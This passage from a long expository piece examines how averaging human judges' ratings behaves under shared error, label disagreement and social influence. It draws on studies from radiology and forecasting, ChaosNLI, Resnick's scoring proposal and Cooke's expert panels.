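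Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts who played in fantasy leagues. The experts estimated the value of players from four or five statistics, without seeing the players' names. Across four groups given different sets of statistics, the average correlation between experts ranged from 0.61 to 0.88, and the model's predictions were within 0.08 of those averages. The test is limited because each group had only three to five people and they estimated the weights and the noise from the experts' own judgments.

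The same experiment also gives evidence of shared error. The experts' estimates correlated with the players' actual values at 0.66 on average. If their errors had been unrelated, two experts' estimates would have correlated with each other at about 0.66 squared, or 0.44. All four groups agreed more closely than that. The radiologists show the same pattern. With a validity of 0.55 and no shared error, they would agree at 0.30, but they agree at 0.40.

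### The Time magazine forecasters

Broomell and Budescu take their main example of the situation they model from Ashton and Ashton (1985), *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*. Thirteen executives, managers and sales staff from other magazines at Time, Inc. forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* would sell in a year. They made 42 forecasts, three for each year from 1965 to 1978, in random order and without knowing the year. For each forecast they received the same five figures, such as the pages of liquor and car advertising in the latest quarter. The correlation between forecasters averaged 0.60.

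A single forecaster missed the true number of pages by 10.5% on average, and the average of all thirteen missed it by 7.2%. Most of the gain came from the first five people. If the forecasters had been equally accurate and their errors unrelated, the full average would have missed by about 2.9%, which is 10.5% divided by the square root of 13. The actual improvement is about what two independent forecasters would have achieved. This comparison is rough because the equivalent number of independent forecasters strictly applies to squared errors, and Ashton and Ashton reported absolute errors. With the correlation of 0.60 between forecasts, the formula gives an equivalent number of 1.6.

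Part of the remaining error arose because the thirteen forecasters, as a group, did not use the five figures well. Ashton and Ashton fitted a statistical model to the same five figures from earlier years and used it to forecast the last four years of the series, with an average error of 4.2%.

Broomell and Budescu list even higher correlations from other fields: 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine. The medical figures come from *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* (Winkler and Poses, 1993), in which four types of physician judged each patient's chances. The economic figures are correlations between the errors of the four econometric models, whereas the *Time* figure of 0.60 is a correlation between people's forecasts.

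Broomell and Budescu conclude from this list that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. Hogarth's formula supports this conclusion even where the correlations are between ratings. If ratings correlate at 0.8, averaging can raise validity by a factor of at most 1/√0.8, a gain of 12%. But the gain may be this small either because the experts are already close to the truth or because they share large errors, which averaging does not remove.

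### Different judges before more judges

If shared error is the main problem, the best new judge is one whose mistakes differ from those of the existing panel. Suppose a hospital replaces five of its ten mammogram readers with five people who read ultrasound scans of the same patients. The newcomers are just as accurate individually, and their shared error is the same size as the mammogram readers' but unrelated to it. The variance of the shared error in the average then halves, from 0.1 to 0.05, and the average's correlation with the disease rises from 0.81 to 0.86. A panel of only mammogram readers would need sixty members to reach the same correlation.

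Hogarth also concluded that the most accurate candidate is not always the best one to add. For the hospital with ten mammogram readers, adding an ultrasound reader whose ratings correlate at only 0.32 with the disease would improve the average as much as adding another mammogram reader whose ratings correlate at 0.55. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) proves more generally that if the members of two groups are equally accurate, the group with less correlated errors has the more accurate average.

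How judges differ also matters. In Broomell and Budescu's model, adding people who have other priorities but see the same evidence helps little, while giving people different evidence can help a lot. When a panel rates chatbot answers, for example, someone who looks up the facts has a cue that people who judge by fluency lack. In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong similarly suggests asking which methods would each contribute something instead of searching for the single best one. The advice also applies to panels of AI judges, whose errors can be correlated too.

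Careless judges also have low correlations with everyone else, so low correlation is not a goal in itself. Broomell and Budescu therefore recommend comparing the agreement between judges with the strength of the evidence. Two judges who correlate at 0.4 are an excellent pair if each cue is a strong guide to the truth, but if each cue is a weak guide, they are probably too similar and a more informative judge should be available.

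In theory, researchers can keep the same judges and use weights to correct for their correlations. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* explains that the best weights favour judges who are accurate and have low correlations with the rest. In practice, researchers have to estimate the correlations, and small errors in the estimates can make the weighted average much less accurate. When Clemen and Winkler weighted the four economic models this way, the mean squared error was usually higher than that of the plain average. In one extreme case, the models forecast growth between 3.3% and 8.5%, and the weighted combination was −9.0%, while actual growth was 6.8%.

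Simpler weights are safer, but choosing them requires knowing which judges are more accurate. At Time, Inc., weights based on an experienced executive's ranking of the forecasters cut the error of the thirteen-person average from 7.2% to 5.7%, while weights based on seniority increased it. No set of weights can remove an error that all the judges make equally. If every radiologist rates a patient's tumour too high by the same amount, any weighted average of their ratings will be too high by that amount.

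### When the shared part is the target

The argument for using different judges holds only if whatever the judges share, apart from their response to quality, is error. People who define the truth as a consensus can reasonably reply that the judges' shared standards may be what the study is meant to measure, in which case adding judges with other standards changes the question.

Suppose the variances in the radiology example describe ratings of tunes by conservatory musicians, and the variance of 0.1 comes from a taste they acquired at the conservatory. If a study is meant to measure how good the tunes sound to conservatory musicians, their taste is part of the target, and the average of ten such musicians correlates with that target at 0.93. Replacing five of them with pop producers, who share an equally strong but unrelated taste, lowers the correlation to 0.86. If the target is instead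 a quality of the tunes that neither group's taste affects, the same replacement raises the correlation from 0.81 to 0.86.

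## The view that disagreement is part of the answer

Conservatory musicians and pop producers may rate the same tunes differently without either group being mistaken. Some researchers say the same of individual judges, who may have good reasons to disagree about a joke or what a sentence implies. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed calling such disagreement "human label variation" and argued that researchers should not discard it.

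### A hundred judges for each item

Some of the best evidence comes from natural language inference, a task that doesn't look like a matter of taste. A judge reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Two widely used datasets, SNLI and MNLI, have five labels for each test item, and researchers treat the majority label as the right answer. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items on which only three of the five original judges had agreed. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers 1,532 items from a related task, in which judges choose the more likely of two explanations for an event.

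| Context | Statement | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise | The person is falling to safety | 3 correct, 2 neither | 50 correct, 50 neither |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 correct, 2 neither | 7 correct, 93 neither |
| Men at a bar describe a blonde woman's "fabulous face and figure" | The men didn't appreciate her figure | 3 incorrect, 2 neither | 56 incorrect, 44 neither |
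| Adrin's hands are cocking a pair of pistols | Adrin is preparing to fire | 3 neither, 2 correct | 94 correct, 5 neither, 1 incorrect |

All four items began with the same three-to-two split. For the headphones and the pistols, the larger panel nearly agreed on the answer that the original majority had rejected, so five judges had been too few. The majority changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For the parachute and the men at the bar, the larger panel was about as divided as the original five judges, despite being twenty times the size.

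Nie and colleagues then asked 100 different people to label 200 items from each of the three sets. They measured the distance between the two panels' label proportions, where zero means the proportions are identical. The distance was between 0.04 and 0.07, whereas a guess that gives every label an equal share was at least 0.30 from the first panel. The majority label, which researchers usually take from these proportions, was less repeatable than the proportions themselves. On the MNLI items, the two panels chose the same majority label only 86% of the time, because a few votes can tip an evenly divided item either way.

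Careless workers could produce such splits, so Nie and colleagues tested everyone on items with near-unanimous answers. About 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI work failed an entry test of five such items. One in ten later items was also a check, and workers whose accuracy fell below 75% had to stop. The remaining workers got about 92% of the checks right. Mistakes at that rate could explain the seven people who thought the woman was definitely listening to music, but hardly an even split.

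The SNLI and MNLI items are weak evidence of how common such splits are, because Nie and colleagues chose them for their low agreement. The items from the related task are its whole development set, and judges tended to be either nearly unanimous or deeply divided on them. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) also found systematic variation among items on which the original MNLI judges had all agreed. Its judges could choose more than one label but chose only one in 83% of their responses. The study concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people, and less from each person being unsure.

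### Harm and offence

Disagreement is easier to accept as part of the answer when the question is about values. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They deliberately chose many borderline requests, and ratings differed most on requests of middling to high harm. The mean doesn't show that spread, which would matter to a company deciding whether its chatbot should answer a request.

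*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate. It attributes their disagreement to different professional frameworks and norms. If so, averaging their ratings would produce a compromise that might not match any framework psychiatrists use.

The strongest criticism targets majority voting. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) calls it "a primary site of demographic discrimination", arguing that the majority's labels overwrite the experience of smaller groups. It adds that agreement statistics make this worse, because researchers can raise them by removing dissenting judges. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) extends the criticism to averages, hypothesizing that they present a value-laden judgment "as if it were a fact". Its evidence concerns the boundary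 between hateful and merely offensive posts in one dataset with three judges per post. A two-to-one split there may only mean that one judge misread the post.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes treating disagreement as information in subjective tasks as "now established", but practice is more mixed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on ChaosNLI and took the majority label of the 100 people as the correct answer, even when they had split almost evenly. A model therefore lost as much for choosing the minority label when the split was 56 to 44 as when it was 94 to 6.

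### Averaging the scores instead of the judgments

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Paul Resnick and colleagues propose a different way to score a system: "average the scores, don't score against the average label". Suppose ten people judge whether each comment in a set breaks a website's rules. The usual method finds the majority label for each comment and counts how often the system matches it. Resnick and colleagues would instead count how often the system matches each person's labels and average the ten results.

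They use two tests to decide when this is the right method. One, which they call *objectivity*, is whether each item has a correct answer apart from people's opinions. Some tasks could be treated either way. A platform may hold that its policy determines whether a post is dehumanising, in which case disagreement only shows that the post is hard to judge. Or it may hold that a post is more dehumanising if 90% of judges say so than if 60% do.

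The other test, *equanimity*, is whether every mistake is equally bad, however obvious the right answer was. A missed tumour does a patient the same harm whether it was easy or hard to see, but a hospital may face more legal trouble for missing one that 90% of radiologists would have caught.

Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against one judge at a time whenever a task fails either test. They call this a pragmatic choice when there is an objective truth but some mistakes are worse than others, because it gives more weight to items on which judges agree. If a task passes both tests, they recommend getting the true answers for at least a sample of items.

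In their proof for tasks without an objective truth, they define a system's usefulness as the average score it would get if one judge were picked at random for each item. The score from any one random pick may be too high or too low, but it is an unbiased estimate because its average over all possible picks equals the usefulness. Using more judges and scoring against each separately makes the estimate less noisy without shifting its average.

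Majority labels do shift it. Suppose 60% of people would say yes to every item and 40% would say no, and a system always says yes. It agrees with a random person 60% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.6. A panel of three has a yes majority if all three say yes, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The system's expected score against the panel is the sum, 0.648. Larger panels raise it further:

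| Judges on the panel | Expected score of a system that always says yes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 101 | 0.98 |

As the panel grows, the score approaches 1, although 40% of people still disagree with every answer the system gives.

The distortion can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Resnick and colleagues imagine that 90% of people say yes to 35% of the items, and 30% say yes to the rest. A system that always says yes agrees with a random person 51% of the time, and one that always says no agrees 49%. Against the majority of three judges, the scores become 48% and 52%. With very large panels they approach 35% and 65%, because the 70% majorities on the second set count as much as the 90% majorities on the first.

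The proof is sound, but it depends on the definition of usefulness. Suppose a website promises to remove a comment if and only if most of its users want it gone. For that website, a system that follows a 60% majority does what it should, and the majority label of a large panel is the right standard. Resnick and colleagues' definition suits a service whose answers please or annoy each user separately.

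### Why means come off better than majority labels

The argument has much less force against a mean of numerical ratings. Suppose k judges give an item the ratings y₁ to yₖ, with a mean of m, and a system gives it a score of s. The gap between the system and judge j can be split at the mean:

s − yⱼ = (s − m) + (m − yⱼ)

Squaring both sides gives the square of each part plus twice their product. When these are averaged over the judges, the product disappears, because (s − m) is the same for every judge and the deviations from a mean add up to zero. This leaves

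average of (s − yⱼ)² = (s − m)² + average of (yⱼ − m)²

The left side is the system's squared error scored against each judge separately. The first term on the right is its squared error against the panel average. The last term is the variance of the judges' ratings, which is the same for every system because it does not contain s.

For example, take an item with ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, which have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.2. A system that gives it 3 has a squared error of 0 against the mean and an average squared error of 3.2 against the individual ratings. For a system that gives it 4, the errors are 1 and 4.2, so it is worse by 1 either way. The two methods' scores differ by the panel's variance, so Resnick and colleagues are wrong to write that they are the same under squared error, but they are right that the choice doesn't affect which system scores better.

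Panel size doesn't affect the expected order of systems either. If judges' ratings vary independently around the consensus value μ with variance σ², a system's score s has an expected squared error of (s − μ)² + σ²/k against the mean of k judges. Changing k changes this error by the same amount for every system.

This also shows that the majority labels reversed the order of the two systems because they rounded each average to yes or no, not because they averaged the votes. Scoring yes as 1 and no as 0 makes the mean the proportion of people who say yes. Against individual votes, the system that always says yes then has a mean squared error of 0.49, and the one that always says no has 0.51. Against the proportions, the errors are 0.322 and 0.342. The gap is 0.02 in both cases, and the system that always says yes stays ahead.

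Other ways of scoring lack this property. Suppose five judges give an item 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, with a mean of 2.6, and a researcher measures the size of each error without squaring it. A system that gives the item 2.6 has no error against the mean, while one that gives it 1 is off by 1.6. But the system that gives it 1 does better against the individual judges, with an average error of 1.6 compared with 1.92. Resnick and colleagues note that panel size can also change results when the score is a correlation.

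Scoring a system against individual ratings doesn't reward it for predicting disagreement either. Under squared error, the best single number is 3 both for the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 and for five ratings of 3. A researcher who wants to distinguish these cases has to ask the system for more than one number. Nie and colleagues compared the probability that each model gave to each label with the proportion of people who chose that label. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing whether a system can predict particular judges' answers or reproduce how often pairs of judges disagree.

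### Whose average it is

A panel average also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose that 70% of a website's users would on average rate a comment 2 for offensiveness, and the other 30% would rate it 4. A very large panel would average about 2.6 if drawn from all users, 3 if drawn equally from the two groups, and 2 if drawn only from the larger group. All three panels could have a reliability close to 1.

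Scoring against one judge at a time doesn't solve this problem. A random user belongs to the larger group 70% of the time, so a system that rates the comment 2 will still beat one that rates it 4. The smaller group has some influence on the score, unlike under a majority vote, but the winning system can still serve it badly. Resnick and colleagues accept that the judges must represent the population of interest, and suggest calculating results separately for groups whose judgments differ.

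In practice, groups do judge the same content differently. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) points to phrases that are acceptable in some groups and offensive in others. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement about the chatbot conversations in DICES. Resnick and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Sen and colleagues in which algorithms that did well against Mechanical Turk workers' labels could do worse against other people's labels. Researchers can estimate a separate consensus for each of 21 countries from the D3code judgments that Korn and Welty used.

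It is less clear how much group membership explains the disagreement. In the *PluriHarms* data, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues argue that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation in ratings is between requests.

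Even these small effects are uncertain. The model behind the 2.3% accounted for differences between requests but not for other differences between the 100 people. It therefore treated 150 ratings by one person almost as if they came from 150 people with the same traits, which makes the effect of any one trait look more certain than it is. A panel balanced by age, gender and politics may represent those groups fairly while most of the disagreement remains within each group.

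### Opinion or carelessness

Someone who believes in a single true score can reply that much of this disagreement is poor work. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, list five sources of trouble in human labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the judge. These can produce labels that look alike, but they need different remedies. Better training may reduce errors, but if it makes people with different values give the same answer, it hides what the study set out to measure.

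Asking the same judge twice helps to separate these sources. What the earlier sections called individual error has two parts:

individual error = lasting difference + momentary variation

When a judge rates the same item twice, a lasting difference from other judges, such as a stricter view of swearing, affects both ratings equally, so only momentary variation makes them differ. Suppose different judges' ratings of an item have a variance of 0.6 around the consensus value, and one judge's repeated ratings have a variance of 0.2 around that judge's own average. Lasting differences then account for the remaining 0.4. Averaging over more judges shrinks both parts at the same rate, and the panel average alone can't be used to tell them apart.

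In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) ran this check on four language tasks. For each task, they chose 50 items that earlier judges had disagreed on. Sixteen people labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
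| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People disagreed with their own earlier answers about 26% of the time and with each other 33% of the time. If there were no lasting differences between people, the two rates would be equal. By this rough calculation, about three-quarters of the disagreement between people would have occurred even if everyone had the same inclinations. Lasting differences account for about a fifth of the disagreement over offensiveness and a third of the disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another, though most people would expect the larger share to be for offensiveness. However, the sample is small, and judges who remember their earlier answers will seem more consistent than they are.

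Given these results, a ChaosNLI split that reappears in a new panel shows that the item reliably divides opinion, but not that there are two groups with settled views. Two panels of 100 would each divide about evenly on the parachute item if half of all people firmly believed each answer, but also if everyone wavered and might give either answer on a given day. The fact that judges usually choose a single label doesn't show that their views are settled either, since a person can give one clear answer today and a different one in two weeks.

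Other studies find more stable judges. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters was low (0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet every repeated rating was within one point of the original, though that is a lenient standard on so short a scale. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tested consistency without repeated ratings by splitting the emotional scenarios each person had rated into two halves. People who departed from the consensus in one half tended to depart from it in the same way in the other, and the study concludes that the differences between raters were largely not noise.

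The *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) provides evidence against this view. When two people scored 250 texts a second time, they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.68) more than either agreed with their own earlier scores. Some of this agreement was likely because the researchers had included texts on which the two had first differed widely, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement. But if the original disagreements had reflected settled opinions, most of them would have remained.

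Researchers rarely collect the ratings needed for such checks. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, *Consistency is Key* found only 56 that reported judges' agreement with themselves. For data without repeated ratings by the same judge, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) looks for votes that are unusual for the judge who cast them, since these are the most likely to be slips.

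Even an attentive judge may give different answers at different times because a sentence has two readings. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify such items by finding those where judges often disagreed both with each other and with their own earlier answers. They asked two experts to sort the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the experts often disagreed, and their final categories did not explain the agreement rates.

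A disagreement that persists when judges repeat a task can still be the result of a mistake. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that separates the difficulty of an item, the stable habits of a judge and variation from one occasion to the next. As an example of stable habits, they imagine two people checking the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge marks it true both times, and the other marks it false both times. Their disagreement is as consistent as any difference in values, and only medical evidence can show that one of them is wrong.

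## How close averages come when the true answer is known

Researchers can test the average of human judgments by asking people about things that have a known answer. Edgeworth asked 96 people separately to guess his weight. Four guessed below 136 pounds and four guessed above 166, but the mean was 151 pounds, which was his actual weight.

He also divided the guesses into six batches of 16 in the order he received them. The batch means ranged from 148 to 155 pounds, and guesses typically differed from their batch mean by about 8.3 pounds. By the square-root rule, the mean of all 96 guesses should then be off by about 0.8 pounds. The exact match was therefore partly luck, but a shared error of more than a pound or two is unlikely. Edgeworth also reported a match for 96 guesses of his height, but he got it by taking a value between the mean and the median (the middle guess in ranked order).

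For another question, he asked 80 people how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a sovereign, a small gold coin. The median answer was 50, and the correct answer is 6. Only about ten people guessed 8 or fewer. Most of the 80 presumably thought of paper as weighing almost nothing, and asking more people who thought the same way would not have helped. When Edgeworth split the answers into two halves, their medians were 55 and 30, both at least five times the correct answer.

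Edgeworth judged the two halves similar enough to support his assumption that guesses scatter in a stable pattern. He gave the true figure only in a footnote.

### Ranking weights

In 1924 the psychologist Kate Gordon published *Group Judgments in the Field of Lifted Weights*, in which 200 students lifted a set of objects and ranked them from lightest to heaviest. She averaged the rankings in groups of different sizes and correlated each average with the true order. Hogarth's formula lets us compare her results with those expected if the students had shared no error. In that case, two students' rankings would correlate at about 0.17, which is the square of 0.41, the average correlation between one student's ranking and the true order.

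| Students averaged | Correlation with the true order | Expected with no shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The observed correlations are only slightly lower than expected. For lifted weights, it is therefore nearly right to assume that a panel's average differs from the truth only because of individual error.

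Gordon's groups never met, so their success did not come from teamwork. In 1932 J. Ridley Stroop showed that the gain is a statistical effect of averaging. Averaging one person's repeated rankings improves accuracy in the same way. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) call the success of crowds a statistical phenomenon, not a social psychological one.

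The statistics guarantee part of the gain. The identity that splits a system's squared error at the panel mean also works with the true answer in place of the system's score:

average squared error of the judges = squared error of their mean + variance of their answers

The variance of the judges' estimates cannot be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the judges' average squared error. This holds for both the banknotes and Edgeworth's weight. A study that reports only that the mean beat the typical judge shows that the judges disagreed, but not how much error they share. To learn that, a researcher has to look at the error left in the mean.

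### Bettors who stay wrong together

Betting on American football looks like a good setting for a wise crowd, because people have money at stake and learn the result every week. Bookmakers publish a point spread for each game, their estimate of how many points the favourite will win by. A bet on the favourite pays only if the team wins by more than the spread.

Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, had fans wager more than $20,000 over a season against spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage. The fans chose favourites more often than underdogs, even when they knew about the disadvantage, and this bias grew as the season went on. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the way fans explained their wins and losses rewarded them for following their intuition.

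Simmons explains the error in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. A fan's first impression answers the easier question of which team will win. The answer is usually the favourite, and people rarely abandon it when they turn to the spread. In a contest at the Wharton business school, where staff and students made 239 predictions over 16 weeks, all of Simmons's competitors likewise picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

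Majority voting makes this kind of error worse, for the same reason that it inflates the score of a system that always says yes. If each bettor independently has a 60% chance of picking the wrong side of a game, the majority vote of 101 bettors will be wrong 98% of the time.

But the error depended as much on the question as on the people. When Simmons and colleagues asked the crowd to predict the difference in points instead of choosing a side of the spread, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. A researcher who suspects that judges share an error can try a different question before looking for new judges. For example, instead of asking a panel whether a comment is acceptable, the researcher might ask how many readers would object to it.

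Judges' confidence does not help identify the questions that most of them get wrong. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied questions with two possible answers and found that people are more confident in an answer if most others also choose it, whether or not it is correct. When the majority is wrong, people who give the wrong answer are therefore more confident than those who give the right one. Koriat also formed imaginary pairs of people and let the more confident member decide. The pairs did better than their better member on questions that most people got right, but following confidence made them do worse on questions that most people got wrong.

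### Extreme guesses and the choice of average

For the banknotes, the mean would have been even further from the truth than the median. The right answer is 6, but one of the 80 people guessed 20,000, and that guess alone adds 250 to the mean.

Lorenz and colleagues found the same problem when they asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions about Switzerland. They compared the mean, median and geometric mean of the students' initial guesses. The geometric mean is the average of the guesses' logarithms, converted back to the original scale, so a guess ten times too high balances one ten times too low.

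| Question | True value | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes in Switzerland in 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
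| Assaults in Switzerland in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The mean was too high on every question, by between 59% and 1,357%. It was closer to the truth than an individual student's guess in only 21% of cases. The guarantee about squared errors still holds, because a few enormous guesses make the judges' average squared error enormous too. On a logarithmic scale, the average was closer than the individual guess in 77% of cases.

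Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the crowd was wise if one uses the geometric mean. That is generous, because the geometric mean was too low on all six questions, and by more than half on two of them, which suggests that the students shared a tendency to guess low. Lorenz and colleagues also acknowledge that there are many reasonable ways to combine guesses, which leaves ample room for "tuning". But their choice can be justified without knowing the answers, since anyone could see from the guesses that most were low and a few were huge.

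Panels that rate essays or chatbot answers are mostly safe from this problem because their scales have a top and a bottom. On a scale from 1 to 5, one careless judge out of five can move the mean by at most 0.8 of a point. Edgeworth made the same observation about examinations, where a fixed maximum and minimum rule out enormous swings. The problem does arise when experts estimate quantities with no upper limit, such as costs, casualties or the size of an eruption.

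### Judges who see one another's answers

The six Swiss questions were part of an experiment on what happens when judges learn what others think. Lorenz and colleagues put the students in groups of twelve, with each student in a separate cubicle, and had them answer every question five times. Depending on the question, the students saw nothing between rounds, the mean of the group's previous answers, or all twelve answers. They earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with the group.

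Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread within groups but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. By the identity above, if the variance shrinks and the error of the mean stays the same, the judges' average squared error must fall by as much as the variance. Individual students therefore became more accurate, on average, by moving towards the group.

Seeing each other's answers also made the groups more misleading to an outsider. In a group of twelve, the truth is most central when six answers lie below it and six above. After the exchange, the truth was about one place further from the centre, nearer the edge of the range of answers and sometimes outside it. The students also became more confident. A researcher who calculated agreement between judges would have found it much higher after the fifth round than after the first, although accuracy had hardly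 improved.

The average did improve slightly in the groups that saw the mean, because most students had guessed too low and a few huge guesses had made the mean far too high. Seeing the mean therefore pulled most students in the right direction. With other questions, the same procedure could have pulled them further from the truth. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends both on how people's initial estimates are distributed and on how much influence is concentrated in a few people. This helps to explain why earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions.

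Discussion may work better than exchanging numbers. WPSU (2018), a public broadcaster in Pennsylvania, reported on an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues with more than 4,000 people at a live event. Everyone estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then groups of five discussed four of them and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 20 individual answers, and even than the average of 1,400.

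People in a discussion can give reasons and share relevant facts they remember. The students in Zurich saw only one another's figures and couldn't tell which were based on knowledge. The Navajas result also depended on keeping several groups apart and averaging their answers. If all 20 people had discussed the question together, they would have produced a single answer, with no other groups' answers to offset its errors.

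### Forty panels of experts

A handful of general-knowledge questions cannot show how often averages come close. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues note in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* that past studies differed so much in context, sample size and method that it is hard to know how far their conclusions generalise. They therefore ran an online experiment with 1,000 questions on 50 subjects. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke instead used 40 panels of experts who had estimated quantities in their own fields whose true values were already on record or came out later. Each panel had at least ten experts and ten such quantities, and together the panels supplied about 10,000 forecasts of 586 quantities.

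For each quantity, the experts gave a median as their best estimate and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. Cooke measured the error of a forecast as its distance from the true value divided by the true value, so a forecast of 150 for something that turns out to be 100 has an error of 0.5, or 50%. He compared the average error of a panel's members, which is the error one would expect from an expert picked at random, with the error of the panel's average forecast. The average forecast's error was only 0.009 lower per panel, just under one percentage point.

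Much of averaging's apparent failure here comes from the way the measure works. The table gives an example in which two experts forecast a quantity whose true value is 100.

| Forecasts | Average error of the two experts | Error of their average forecast | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 150 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 150 and 250 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 50 and 10,000 | 4,975% | 4,925% | 50 points |

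Averaging reduces this kind of error only if the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. If both are too high, the error of the average equals the experts' average error. With squared errors, there would be some gain whenever the forecasts differed. The measure also treats high and low forecasts unequally. A forecast of a positive quantity can be too low by at most 100%, but there is no limit to how far it can be too high, so averaging can never reduce the error on any quantity by more than 200 percentage points, however large the errors are.

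Some of the errors in Cooke's data were so large that the error of the average forecast, averaged over the 40 panels, was 23,221, or more than two million %. Dividing by the true value inflates the errors for tiny quantities. For example, a forecast of 1 for something that turns out to be 0.001 has an error of 99,900%. For one very small quantity, the panel's average was out by a factor of about a hundred million. Even when Cooke left out every quantity below 0.1, the mean error kept growing as he added more forecasts, because new extreme values kept turning up.

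Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. The square-root rule assumes that errors have a typical size, so that adding judges makes the average steadier. If errors are fat-tailed enough, each new expert could make an error larger than all the previous ones combined. In Cooke's data, averages from panels with more experts tended to have slightly larger errors.

This explains why averaging did little to reduce the total error, but a reduction of 0.009 is still surprisingly small. If three experts in ten put a quantity 30% too low and the other seven put it at least 30% too high, averaging would reduce the error by 0.18, twenty times as much. Cooke found that experts on a panel tended only moderately to err on the same side, so cases like this should have been common.

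The result also depends on taking the mean of the experts' best estimates. In an earlier analysis of 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues pooled the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights and took the median of the pooled distribution. This median had an average error of 3.8, compared with 1,472 for the mean of the best estimates.

Cooke concludes from this that forecasts that include uncertainty are better than single numbers. Another explanation is that any median resists extreme values. If nine experts expect a quantity to be about 100 and another expects 10,000, the mean is about 1,090, but the pooled median stays near 100. A plain median of the experts' best estimates would also resist the outlier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including uncertainty.

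### Agreement among the experts

Cooke also tested whether experts who agree with their colleagues are more accurate, using a different measure of accuracy. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of true values should fall below the stated range, 5% above it, and 45% between the median and each end of the range. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would depart from these proportions by at least as much as the actual expert did. It is close to 0 for an expert whose ranges are so narrow that they often miss the true value.

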